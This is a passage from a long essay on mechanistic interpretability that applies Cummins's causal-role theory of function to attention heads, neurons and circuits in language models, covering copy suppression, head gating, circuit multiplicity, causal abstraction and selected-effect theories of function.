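This explains the puzzling behaviour in IOI. By layer 10, two name movers have already raised the score for "Mary", which also occurs in the sentence, so head 10.7 lowers it. It also explains why the suppression weakened when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers. The suppression reduces the lead for "Mary", but it improves the model's predictions on ordinary text, where earlier layers often wrongly predict that a word will be repeated.

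In Cummins's terms, the component capacity $\phi$ stays the same while the target capacity $\psi$ changes. "Negative name mover" and "anti-induction head" describe the consequences of $\phi$ for two narrow targets, and "copy suppression" describes what the head does in both. The remaining 23% of the head's effect may belong to other functions or to a more exact version of copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues also can't predict how strongly the head will act in a given context.

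### Roles that depend on the other heads

A head's contribution can also depend on which other heads are active. Suppose head $a$ writes a signal that head $b$ turns into the right answer and head $c$ turns into a wrong one. The same output from $a$ then helps when $b$ is active without $c$, and hurts when $c$ is active without $b$.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) looked for such dependence in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their method gives each head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They freeze the model's weights and adjust the gates to make the correct text as probable as possible. They then continue the adjustment twice from the same point, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head is "facilitating" if its gate stays high despite the push towards 0, and "interfering" if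 its gate stays low despite the push towards 1. If the gate follows the push both times, the head is "irrelevant".

They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds for each model and task. On questions about syntax, 72.1% of the heads in the smallest model were facilitating in at least one run, but only 1.2% were in all ten. 57.2% were interfering in at least one run. Since 72.1% and 57.2% add up to 129.3%, at least 29% of the heads were facilitating in one run and interfering in another. The roles were steadier in mathematics, where 38.3% of the same model's heads were facilitating in all ten runs.

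Nam and colleagues conclude that heads may lack fixed, independent roles and instead belong to overlapping groups, each of which can do the task. The result is a strong reason for caution about heads studied in a partly ablated model, but weaker evidence about the intact model, where every gate is fully open and to which Cummins's definition applies. Different inputs change how much each head writes, so something similar could happen without gates, but this experiment doesn't measure it.

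A variant of the method fits gates that disable one way of posing a task and preserve another. Nam and colleagues used it to separate learning a task from examples and following a written instruction. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth, turning singular nouns into plurals. Gates meant to disable instruction-following reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with examples fell only to 92%. Gates meant to disable learning from examples did so completely, but they also reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. Some heads involved in working out the task from examples may therefore also help to follow instructions or form the plural.

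### What an unqualified label claims

On Cummins's definition, these function claims can all be true at once. An induction head can function as a copier relative to the model's ability to continue repeated text, and as a source of position information relative to its ability to do indirect object identification (IOI), just as a worker on an assembly line can have one function for each product.

The difficulty arises when a researcher doesn't say which inputs the function is relative to. "Head 9.9 is a name mover" suggests that the head mainly moves names and will keep doing so in new text. The IOI experiments didn't measure what the head mainly does across ordinary text, whereas McDougall and colleagues measured this for head 10.7.

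Part of the label generalises because the head's matrix is fixed. The head should copy a name in any text where it attends to one and the residual stream at that position resembles the tested inputs. Context affects what a head does mostly through the attention weights. Head 1.4, for example, did different things because it attended to different tokens.

One remedy is to state the qualifications every time, for example "on sentences from these templates, at the final 'to', head 9.9 copies the name it attends to, and this helps to explain the model's preference for that name". Such a claim matches the evidence, but it can't be used to predict what the head will do on other text, and prediction is one of the main reasons for wanting to know a component's function. Someone who plans to delete a head because it contributes to one unwanted behaviour needs to know what else it does.

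Experiments can measure how widely a claim about a component's function applies across inputs. Yavuz asked small models two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The final answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their values from the simpler question about the main character. In Qwen3-1.7B, the typical patch reduced the final answer's lead over the intermediate answer by 1.52 times the original lead, enough to put the intermediate answer ahead.

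The result carried over to rephrased questions, where subsets of the 12 neurons ranked almost exactly as before, with a typical rank correlation of 0.98. It barely carried over to different questions. When Yavuz patched the same neurons while the model answered another two-step question, using values from that question's own first step, the lead typically fell by only 0.18 of its size. It is therefore reasonable to claim that these neurons help to answer this question however it is worded, but not that they carry the intermediate answer in two-step questions in general.

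McDougall and colleagues widened the claim by choosing the prediction of ordinary text as their target. This takes a lot of work, and they needed a whole paper for one head. The result is also an average, which can hide a rare but important role. A head that suppressed copying on 99% of texts and did something dangerous on the rest could still score very well.

### Choosing finer parts

Another remedy is to treat features, rather than heads and neurons, as the components. If a neuron has three functions because three features share it, researchers can give each feature its own function. In the four-neuron example, a researcher could remove "cat" by subtracting (1, 1, 0, 0) when that feature is active, and neuron 1 would still respond to chairs and bread.

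Researchers don't know in advance which features a real network uses. They often look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hope that each direction will have a single meaning. A related idea is to divide the weights instead of the activity. For head 1.4, this would mean finding one part of its weights that makes it attend to preceding tokens and another that makes it act as an induction head. Researchers could then ablate each part separately.

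The value of a dictionary of features depends on whether the features exist in the model or are products of the method that found them. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), a lay overview, describes how confidence in such dictionaries fell during 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. Features that had looked precise also turned out to be vague, so that one labelled "God" might respond to anything awe-inspiring, or to text with no apparent connection. If two dictionaries divide the same activity differently, then "this feature has one function" is true only relative to a dictionary, and the researcher has made the claim depend on the choice of dictionary instead of the choice of inputs.

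It is also somewhat circular to choose parts because each seems to have a single role and then report that they have single roles. The claim becomes informative if the parts could fail a test that wasn't used to select them. For example, researchers can test whether the parts predict the effect of an ablation on new text, or whether they reappear when someone trains a second dictionary.

It isn't even clear what counts as finding a unit with a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) identifies several criteria that researchers use: the unit might respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or resist being split into smaller units. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. A feature that responds only to cats meets the first, but it might fail the causal-role criterion because the model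 uses it to predict "fur" in one context and to choose a pronoun in another. Only the causal-role criterion comes close to Cummins's $\phi$.

Splitting components into finer parts may also be less necessary than many researchers assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons are as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders. If so, replacing neurons with those features would not necessarily make an explanation smaller. Some neurons may seem polysemantic only because researchers looked at too few inputs. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory study of Gemma-2-2B, found that some neurons that seemed polysemantic on a single prompt could become interpretable when the researcher compared slightly different prompts.

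### Goodfire's case for single neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, made a much stronger version of this argument in an essay published on October 15, 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the essay's main estimates for Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two poles. By this count, roughly 90% of poles do essentially one thing, many with minor extensions of it. About 7% do two related things, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

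Cammarata had earlier helped to spread the opposite view, partly through the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He now thinks this neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activity the other way. Another neuron seemed to respond to a mix of "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali, but the addresses, once decoded, contained words with "pr" in them.

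Cammarata's general explanation is "recursive generalization". One neuron started out detecting the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the beginning and end of this chain would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata's account is that features share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, whereas on the superposition account, unrelated features share neurons because they rarely occur together.

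*AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, though the two figures were measured differently. Sampling error on the 70% is about four percentage points either way, but there is more uncertainty about what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary. Mowshowitz warns that the audit's 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023.

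The looseness matters because a general enough description can cover almost any set of inputs. "Detects V shapes" is a good description because it leads to risky predictions, and some of them came true. The neuron responds to pool tables, which nobody would expect of a detector for cats and cars, and doesn't respond to a dobermann's face. The account of "iy" and "do it yourself" is a plausible history, but it is less useful for predicting which phrase the neuron will respond to next. A useful test would be to compare how well people predict a neuron's response to new inputs when given only the general description with how well they do when given two or three narrower ones.

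Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, a neuron with a single meaning may have more than one function. Most of these descriptions cover only what triggers a neuron. The V-shape neuron could help the network recognise foxes, cats and cars, and would then have a function relative to each. Nanda similarly worries that a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something quite different when it fires together with another neuron. In the four-neuron example, the meaning of neuron 1 depended in this way on which other neuron fired with it. A clean description of a neuron would let researchers state $\phi$ once and reuse it, but for each $\psi$ they would still have to intervene on the neuron and check that the network uses it.

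## The liberality objection and the many circuits that fit

A neuron that detects V shapes may have one function in recognising foxes and another in recognising cars. It may have many others too, because almost any effect of a part helps to explain something about the whole. The liberality objection to Cummins's account is that if nearly every effect counts as a function for some target, we learn very little by calling an effect a function.

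Cummins argued against other theories of function on the grounds that any effect of a part contributes to some activity or condition of the whole. The appendix, for example, keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis. Critics have used the same premise against him, because his own definition lets the researcher choose the target capacity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives two of their examples. Ruth Millikan points to the thumping of the heart, which Cummins's account can treat just as it treats pumping. Paul Griffiths imagines a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. The dirt helps to explain how the pipe controls the flow of liquid, but it seems odd to say that the dirt has a function.

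### Cummins's reply

Cummins had worked through the heart-sound case himself. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and together these make up a "circulatory noise". The heartbeat makes the noise throb, and because the heart can beat at different rates, the system can produce the noise at different tempos. All of this is true, and it explains a capacity of the system by citing a capacity of the heart. His reply is that such an analysis explains very little. The interest of an analysis depends on three things:

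- how much less sophisticated the cited capacities are than the target capacity,
- how different they are from it in type, and
- how complex the organisation is that connects them.

These criteria go together, because parts that differ greatly from the whole need a lot of organisation to produce what the whole does. A machine that solves logic problems does well on all the criteria if its parts can only store ones and zeros. Circulatory noise does badly, because the analysis explains a noise by other noises that simply occur together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the dirt does badly too, because obstructing a flow is neither simpler than controlling it nor really different from it.

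Cummins admits that the criteria give no sharp boundary. Talk of functions makes less and less sense as organisation matters less, which he concedes may be "philosophically disappointing". Critics have found the reply vague. One of them, Davies, would ascribe functions only within hierarchically organised systems, where the effect must result from the system's lower-level organisation. The heartbeat also makes the breastbone vibrate, but this contributes to no larger capacity of the circulatory system, so Davies doesn't count it as a function. That is a clearer rule, though it still assumes that we know which larger capacities to consider. (The main rival to Cummins's account adds a requirement about history instead, which for a network would mean its training.)

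According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cummins thinks that no objective line separates genuine functions from other effects, and that researchers' interests decide which effects count as functions. He is less permissive in his 1975 paper. He allows there that the heart could function as a noise-maker in an explanation of some psychological capacity, but says he can't take seriously the idea that all such distinctions are arbitrary. The two positions are compatible if researchers choose which capacity to explain based on their interests, and the system determines how much its organisation contributes to that capacity.

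The circulatory noise example has a counterpart in transformers. Every component affects the length of the final vector in the residual stream, so head 9.9 "functions as a length-contributor" relative to that length. But every component contributes in the same way, by adding a vector, and the analysis needs little organisation beyond the addition. The IOI analysis meets the criteria much better. One head signals where a name first occurred, another uses the signal to steer attention, and neither could choose between "Mary" and "John" alone. The criteria therefore give researchers good reason to ignore the length analysis.

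They are less useful when two analyses of the *same* capacity are equally simple and equally organised. This problem differs from liberality, which concerns one part with many functions. If several analyses of one capacity pass the same tests, the evidence hasn't settled how the model does the task. Both problems also differ from redundancy, where the model really contains two mechanisms that can each do the job, so an analysis has to describe both to be complete.

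### Two readings of one small network

A made-up network shows how rival analyses arise. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its two hidden neurons are

$$u = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad v = \max(0,\, 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 1),$$

and its output is $3u - 2v$, which counts as "on" above 0.5.

| Inputs | $u$ | $v$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
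| Exactly one is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If we count $u$ as on at 1 or above and $v$ as on only at 3, then $u$ is an OR gate, $v$ is an AND gate, and the network computes "OR but not AND". We could just as well set the cut-offs the other way, so that $u$ is the AND gate and $v$ the OR gate. Both readings fit every activation and output, and each uses one OR and one AND, so Cummins's criteria can't separate them.

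An interchange intervention can distinguish whether $u$ is the OR gate or the AND gate. Suppose we run the network on inputs 0 and 1, which makes $u$ and $v$ both 1, and then set $u$ to 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The output becomes 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, so it stays on. This is correct if $u$ is the OR gate, because that gate was already on. If $u$ were the AND gate, the intervention would have switched it on, and the output should have gone off. Treating $u$ as the OR gate also predicts the correct output for every other combination of the two neurons' values.

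Intervening can resolve an ambiguity that observation leaves open, but it doesn't always. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then enumerated its possible explanations. They ran every subnetwork by itself and found 85 that got every answer right. On average, each of these had 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 different ways in total.

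When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. Preferring the sparsest explanation still left more than one, and the researchers doubt that one additional node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

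These counts probably overstate the problem for a researcher who applies every available test. The 85 subnetworks passed only a test of faithfulness, and some might have failed a test of completeness. XOR also constrains explanations very little, since it has only four combinations of inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. But a larger network trained on a richer task, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

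### When disjoint sets of neurons each change the answer

Yavuz studied the same question in pre-trained language models, using the 12-neuron patches that usually make a model prefer the intermediate answer to a two-step question ("Simba") over the final one ("Scar"). Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could patch every subset and see which ones were enough to flip the preference.

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest flipping subset for *The Lion King* | Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets |
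|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer, but in more than half of the flipped questions, two sets with no neurons in common each had the same effect as the whole group. This alone doesn't show that the model has two circuits for the question, or that the question has two correct analyses.

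Neither conclusion follows. Effects within these groups were roughly additive, and additive effects can produce disjoint sets. Suppose that patching any one of the 12 neurons reduces the lead of "Scar" by 1. If the lead is 3.5, patching any four neurons will reverse it, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the lead is 6.5, reversing it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven drawn from 12 must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs.

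The results fit this account. Of the 15 flipped questions where the original lead was below 4, 13 had disjoint flipping subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the results for one model and calls the comparison exploratory. A single analysis that cites all 12 contributions therefore covers every subset, so no rival analyses are needed.

The results don't look like redundancy either. If two sets of neurons each supplied the answer independently, the answer would stay the same when only one set was disturbed, but here disturbing either set changed it. This argument isn't conclusive, because the patch pushes the model towards "Simba" as well as removing "Scar". Some of the effect also comes from disruption alone, since the lead still typically fell by 85% to 92% when Yavuz took the replacement values from an unrelated two-step question.

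### The smallest set of heads that carries the answer

A similar exhaustive test on attention heads gave a tidier result. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied IOI in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture, which another project had trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. In each model they took the 14 most influential heads and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair repeat different names and so have different right answers. Each test replaced the chosen heads' outputs at the last token with their outputs on the other prompt, and counted as a success if the model then preferred that prompt's answer.

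GPT-2 small needed three heads to succeed more than 90% of the time, and each of the other five models needed two. He and colleagues then extended the search to all 144 heads. No pair was enough in GPT-2 small, but exactly one pair was enough in each of the other five, so for this question those models each have a unique smallest sufficient set of heads.

The three-head result doesn't contradict the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, because the two studies explain different capacities. The three heads can redirect the answer while the rest of the model works normally, but they couldn't produce it without the heads that detect the repeated name. If a paper reports "the circuit has three heads" without stating the test, readers may wrongly see a contradiction.

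The size of the smallest set also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 95% instead of 90%, some of the models that differ only in their seed need two heads and others need three. In one of these models, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. A small change in one success rate can move a set across the threshold, so a different count doesn't necessarily mean a different mechanism.

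Measuring success on a sample of prompts adds another source of error. If a researcher tests many sets of components and reports the best one, chance affects which set scores best. A simulation by He and colleagues tested this common practice with thresholds that no set of the stated size actually reached; the best set fell half a percentage point short. The reported set still appeared to reach the threshold 38% of the time with 100 prompts per set, and 16% of the time with 2,000.

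They also point out that a single example can show that some set of at most three heads is enough, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set, which in larger models meant testing up to 165,600 pairs of heads. Calling something *the* circuit for a task also requires ruling out alternatives, though researchers usually support the claim with a single example.

### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

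Researchers rarely enumerate every circuit. They run an automated search and publish the circuit it returns, but a second search may return a different one. Two papers from the summer of 2026 disagree about how much this matters.

In June, Bayat Makou and colleagues argued that the differences between circuits are mostly superficial. They divided the vocabulary into bands by word frequency and searched for the circuit that continues a repeated sequence in each band, running each search three times on fresh samples. The circuits differed considerably. Two circuits from different bands shared, on average, 37% to 76% of their combined connections, depending on the model.

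If the connections found only for rare words did something special for rare words, they should help little with common ones. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections specific to one band to the core that all conditions shared. In the largest model, this raised accuracy almost as much on the other bands (by 0.733) as on that band (by 0.756). In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of the full circuits' performance.

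To check that their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. In six models, direct ablations showed that the two rules depended on different components. The searches found different circuits for the two rules, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

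In August, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same software with different defensible settings would report the same thing. He or she varied seven kinds of choice, including the ablation, the performance measure and the sample of prompts, and 7,561 of the 15,840 combinations produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% of their connections or less.

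Mahale converted each circuit into a standard statement about which layers dominate and how widely the circuit is spread, the kind a company might file with a regulator. Two analysts would file different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common mainly to late ones.

Mahale also answers the June paper directly. If the circuits were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences. They agreed on 60% of sentences, which sounds respectable but is close to what chance would produce. The usual correction for chance is Cohen's kappa,

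$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Mahale measured 0.015.

The two designs differ in ways that explain much of the conflict.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Task and models | Continuing a repeated sequence, five Pythia models | IOI, GPT-2 small |
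| What varied | The words, with one search method and fixed settings for each model | The search method, ablation, measure, threshold and prompts |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the model's own, above 70 million parameters | About 51% for the smallest circuits, 95% for the largest |
| Test of sameness | Whether connections help on other inputs | Whether circuits are right on the same sentences |

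The accuracy row matters most because a third of Mahale's circuits have only ten connections, and circuits of that size choose the right name about as often as random guessing would. Such a circuit isn't an adequate analysis of IOI in Cummins's sense, so the fact that it differs from other circuits is no evidence that IOI has many adequate analyses. But its poor accuracy shows that published settings can produce a poor circuit without warning, which a regulator would need to know.

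The most accurate circuits also had a kappa below 0.05, which is harder to dismiss. But the June results may not be very different on this measure. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the four larger models. Those circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy, depending on the model, and circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. Raw agreement therefore can't show that the June circuits fail on the same prompts. The researchers' case depends on the transfer of connections between bands, which is better evidence because it tests what the connections do.

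Two circuits that make unrelated errors may still use the same mechanism. They could share a core but each lack a few different connections, so that each fails on the sentences where its missing connections matter. The early-layer and late-layer statements could arise in a similar way, if each search kept more of one end of a circuit that runs through the whole model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible explanations for the variation. The search may be unstable, so that repeating it gives a different result. Several subsets of the same network may reproduce the behaviour equally well. Or the model may have several independent pathways, and only this would be redundancy. Their results support the first two explanations but don't establish the third. One of their checks counts against complete redundancy. Removing a circuit and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to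 zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to less than half a percent for the others. An intact second pathway outside the circuit would have kept the model working.

### Alignments that do the computing themselves

Causal abstraction, which was meant to be the strict test, is strict only if there are limits on the alignment, the map from activations to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that the test becomes trivial if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. With non-linear maps, the interchange interventions succeeded over 80% of the time even in untrained, randomly initialised models.

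Suppose a layer has a different activation for every input. A sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variables, and record those as the layer's "content". When the experiment changes one variable, the map can pick whatever activation makes the rest of the network give the answer that the algorithm predicts. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly, even though the map did the computing. This is another form of the liberality objection, since we can't learn which algorithm a network uses from a method that finds any algorithm in any network.

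If researchers allow only linear maps, the problem doesn't arise. But a linear map can find a variable only if the network stores it linearly, and some networks may not. The dilemma in the title is that a restrictive map may miss the true analysis, while a permissive one may fit any analysis.

### What the proposed restrictions would exclude

Cummins's criteria exclude analyses like the one of the final vector's length, where the parts all do the same simple thing. They would also count against an alignment that leaves the network's organisation with nothing to explain. But the two readings of the XOR network meet these criteria equally well, as do many of the readings Méloux and colleagues counted. Davies's requirement of hierarchical organisation doesn't help choose between readings either, because a rival circuit can have as many levels as the original.

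Restricting alignments to linear maps removes the successes in untrained networks, but many rivals remain. The search that began with subnetworks found tens of thousands of readings that each assigned a gate to a single neuron, so they didn't depend on elaborate maps. A researcher can also run the same alignment search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the search does as well there, its success on the trained network isn't evidence about what the network learned. This control doesn't require assuming that the network stores everything linearly.

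Content-matched controls, like the one that exposed the 12 "capital" neurons, guard against mistakes about the component capacity $\phi$. They help less when several sets of components all carry the relevant content, because each set will pass the control.

Stability is the most demanding of these restrictions. Mahale proposes that an analyst list the defensible settings in advance, repeat the analysis with all of them, and accept a claim only if a set proportion of the results agree, such as 80%. The most common claim about IOI reached 41% agreement. Fixing the performance measure, the most influential single choice, reduced disagreement between pairs of results only from 73% to 59%. Comparing only which layers dominate in circuits of equal size reduced it to 27%.

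Agreement among analysts is good evidence when their methods could have disagreed, but the proposal has two weaknesses. First, the result depends on which settings count as defensible. If these include settings that accept circuits with 51% accuracy, almost any claim will look unstable. Second, some settings change which capacity is being explained. Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of ablation can determine whether the target capacity includes working out positions. Two analysts who choose different ablations may then give different answers without either being wrong, because their function claims are relative to different targets.

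Requiring stability across training seeds makes sense for a claim about how models of some kind solve a task, but not for a claim about head 9.9 in GPT-2 small. The models that He and colleagues compared are different systems, and a head can have a function in one without having a counterpart in another. The same holds for larger models. Recalling a country's capital with at least 99.9% accuracy takes exactly two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and exactly three in models from the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion.

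Even then, two models with different circuits may follow the same procedure. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to check this without first stating the procedure. They make altered copies of a model by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. They then test whether a second model's internal activity resembles that of the copies as closely as the original's does. The score is near 1 if the two models can't be distinguished by this comparison and near 0 if they always can.

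To validate the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and built 100 transformers for each. Transformers with the same algorithm had high similarity scores. Scores averaged 0.43 between different algorithms among the four that sort the list, and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On IOI, scores averaged 0.73 among Pythia models and 0.92 among GPT-2 models, but only 0.13 between the two families. So the method can group analyses that differ only superficially and still separate others. However, it requires specifying which components lie outside the circuit, so any mistake in identifying the circuit affects the comparison.

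None of these restrictions guarantees a single analysis, and Cummins's definition doesn't require one. It makes a function relative to an analysis, so two adequate analyses can each support true function claims. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions. Either analysis will do for someone who only wants predictions, but someone who wants to know whether neuron $u$ is an OR gate or an AND gate has to keep looking for an intervention for which the two readings predict different results.

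Having many circuits that fit is also less of a problem for a claim about a component than for a claim about a whole circuit. Mahale's statements conflict on layers and size, but none concerns whether head 9.9 copies names. The copy score comes from the head's own matrix, so redrawing the circuit around the head doesn't change it. It is still uncertain whether every adequate analysis of IOI would cite the copying. A study like Mahale's could measure this by discarding the inaccurate circuits and counting how many of the rest include the head's connection to the output.

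## Whether training gives components functions in a stronger sense

Calling head 10.10 a "backup" name mover suggests that GPT-2 small has the head in case the main name movers fail. A part's Cummins function is its contribution to some capacity, which doesn't explain why the part is there or determine whether it would be broken if it stopped contributing. On selected-effect theories, both depend on the part's history.

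The simplest version comes from the philosopher Larry Wright, who proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they thump, so their function is to pump blood. The theory also answers the liberality objection without relying on how interesting an analysis is. The dirt in Griffiths's pipe is not there because it acts as a valve, so that is not its function.

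Cummins agreed that the heart isn't there because it makes sounds, but added that it isn't there because it pumps blood either. He thought that any sense of "because" that makes Wright's claim true needs explaining as much as "function" does.

Selection is the usual explanation of functions in this stronger sense. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan says roughly that a thing has a "proper function" if it was copied from ancestors whose effects helped to keep the line going, and if the trait was selected over actual competitors because of those effects. Without the second condition, every stage of a repeating cycle would have a proper function, because each stage helps to bring about its own return.

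On this definition, a part can malfunction. A deaf ear has the function of enabling hearing, since it descends from ears that lasted because they enabled hearing. On Cummins's definition, a part must be able to perform its function, so a completely deaf ear doesn't have that function. Millikan gives the example of the rain cycle, in which clouds have the Cummins function of producing rain, though a cloud that produces none isn't malfunctioning. But she doesn't think the two definitions compete, because the first concerns why a thing is there and the second concerns how a system works.

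The difference would matter if a head changed. Suppose someone trains GPT-2 small further on computer code, and head 9.9 loses its ability to copy names. In Cummins's sense, the head no longer has the function of copying names. It can be malfunctioning in Millikan's sense only if the original training gave it that function.

### Malfunction without a history

Some of Cummins's defenders accept that his account has no place for malfunction. Christopher Boorse says a can opener that can't open cans has the *intended* function of opening them, but not the function. Davies thinks people who call a part dysfunctional are projecting their own wishes onto the system.

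Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, argues that neither concession is necessary, because "able to pump" is incomplete until we say under what conditions. A failing heart can't pump efficiently unaided, but it may with medication or surgery. Conley distinguishes triggering conditions, which set off a disposition, from basis conditions, which a thing must meet to have the disposition at all. The same condition can be of either kind. Suppose a rocket's tank is empty. An engineer planning tomorrow's launch will say that the rocket can launch, since filling the tank is just one more step, but someone watching a villain run for the launch button will say that it can't.

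On Conley's account, two dispositions are equivalent if they have the same manifestation and their triggering and basis conditions, taken together, are the same. A functional analysis explains the whole class of equivalent dispositions. A dysfunctional part has a disposition in that class, but one with more triggering conditions than the standard member has.

We can apply this to ablation. The ablated head still computes its output, but the experimenter stops the output from reaching the residual stream. If we treat "the output reaches the stream" as an extra triggering condition, head 9.9 still has the function of copying names but falls short of the standard. This also helps explain the word "backup", because, as Conley points out, a backup's function is to step in when the primary system fails to perform its function.

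Conley deliberately leaves open what sets the standard, and mentions statistics, design, evolutionary history and human attitudes as options. In an ablation experiment, the intact model is the standard because the researcher chose it. The published weights are sometimes a less arbitrary standard. If a faulty download makes head 9.9 write noise, the head is broken compared with the original, regardless of what, if anything, training selected.

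Karen Neander, another leading selected-effect theorist, argued in 2017 that physiologists explaining how bodies work don't use Cummins's notion as he originally defined it. They use, for example, the notion of a normal function, which a particular heart may be unable to perform. If Conley is right, this calls for adding a standard to Cummins's definition rather than abandoning it. *Biological functions and dysfunctions* (2024) combines the two traditions more closely. On its account, functions are dispositions for which a trait was selected, and a trait is dysfunctional if it lacks them. This account would apply to an attention head only if training is a kind of selection.

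### Cummins's argument about natural selection

Cummins argued that not even natural selection explains why an organism has a part. Many single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, which removes excess water in fresh water. Some marine species have one too, although they have the opposite problem. The vacuole's presence almost certainly has the same explanation in both, so the explanation can't be that it removes excess water.

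On this view, the organism has a vacuole because it inherited a genetic plan that specifies one. Mutations alter plans regardless of what the resulting structures do. Cummins writes that "natural selection cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". The success of organisms with vacuoles may explain why such organisms exist, but not why they have vacuoles.

McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, replies that a structure's function doesn't affect which mutations occur but strongly affects which plans survive, and that this partly explains why we find the structure today. Millikan adds that if an ancestor survived because of a trait, the trait helps explain why the present animal, and hence its trait, exists. Cummins could answer that this explains why the animal exists, but not why it has the trait.

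A stronger reply starts from cumulative selection, which Neander emphasised. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur 2026) illustrates it with an example adapted from Richard Dawkins, a lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. At one random guess per second, finding a particular phrase would take about $10^{25}$ years. If each correct letter stays in place once found, it takes about ten minutes. Keeping a correct letter doesn't influence the next spin, but it determines what the next correct letter is added to. Similarly, selection affects which plans mutation can produce later by removing some plans now. Cummins's claim that success has no effect on plans is therefore too strong over many generations.

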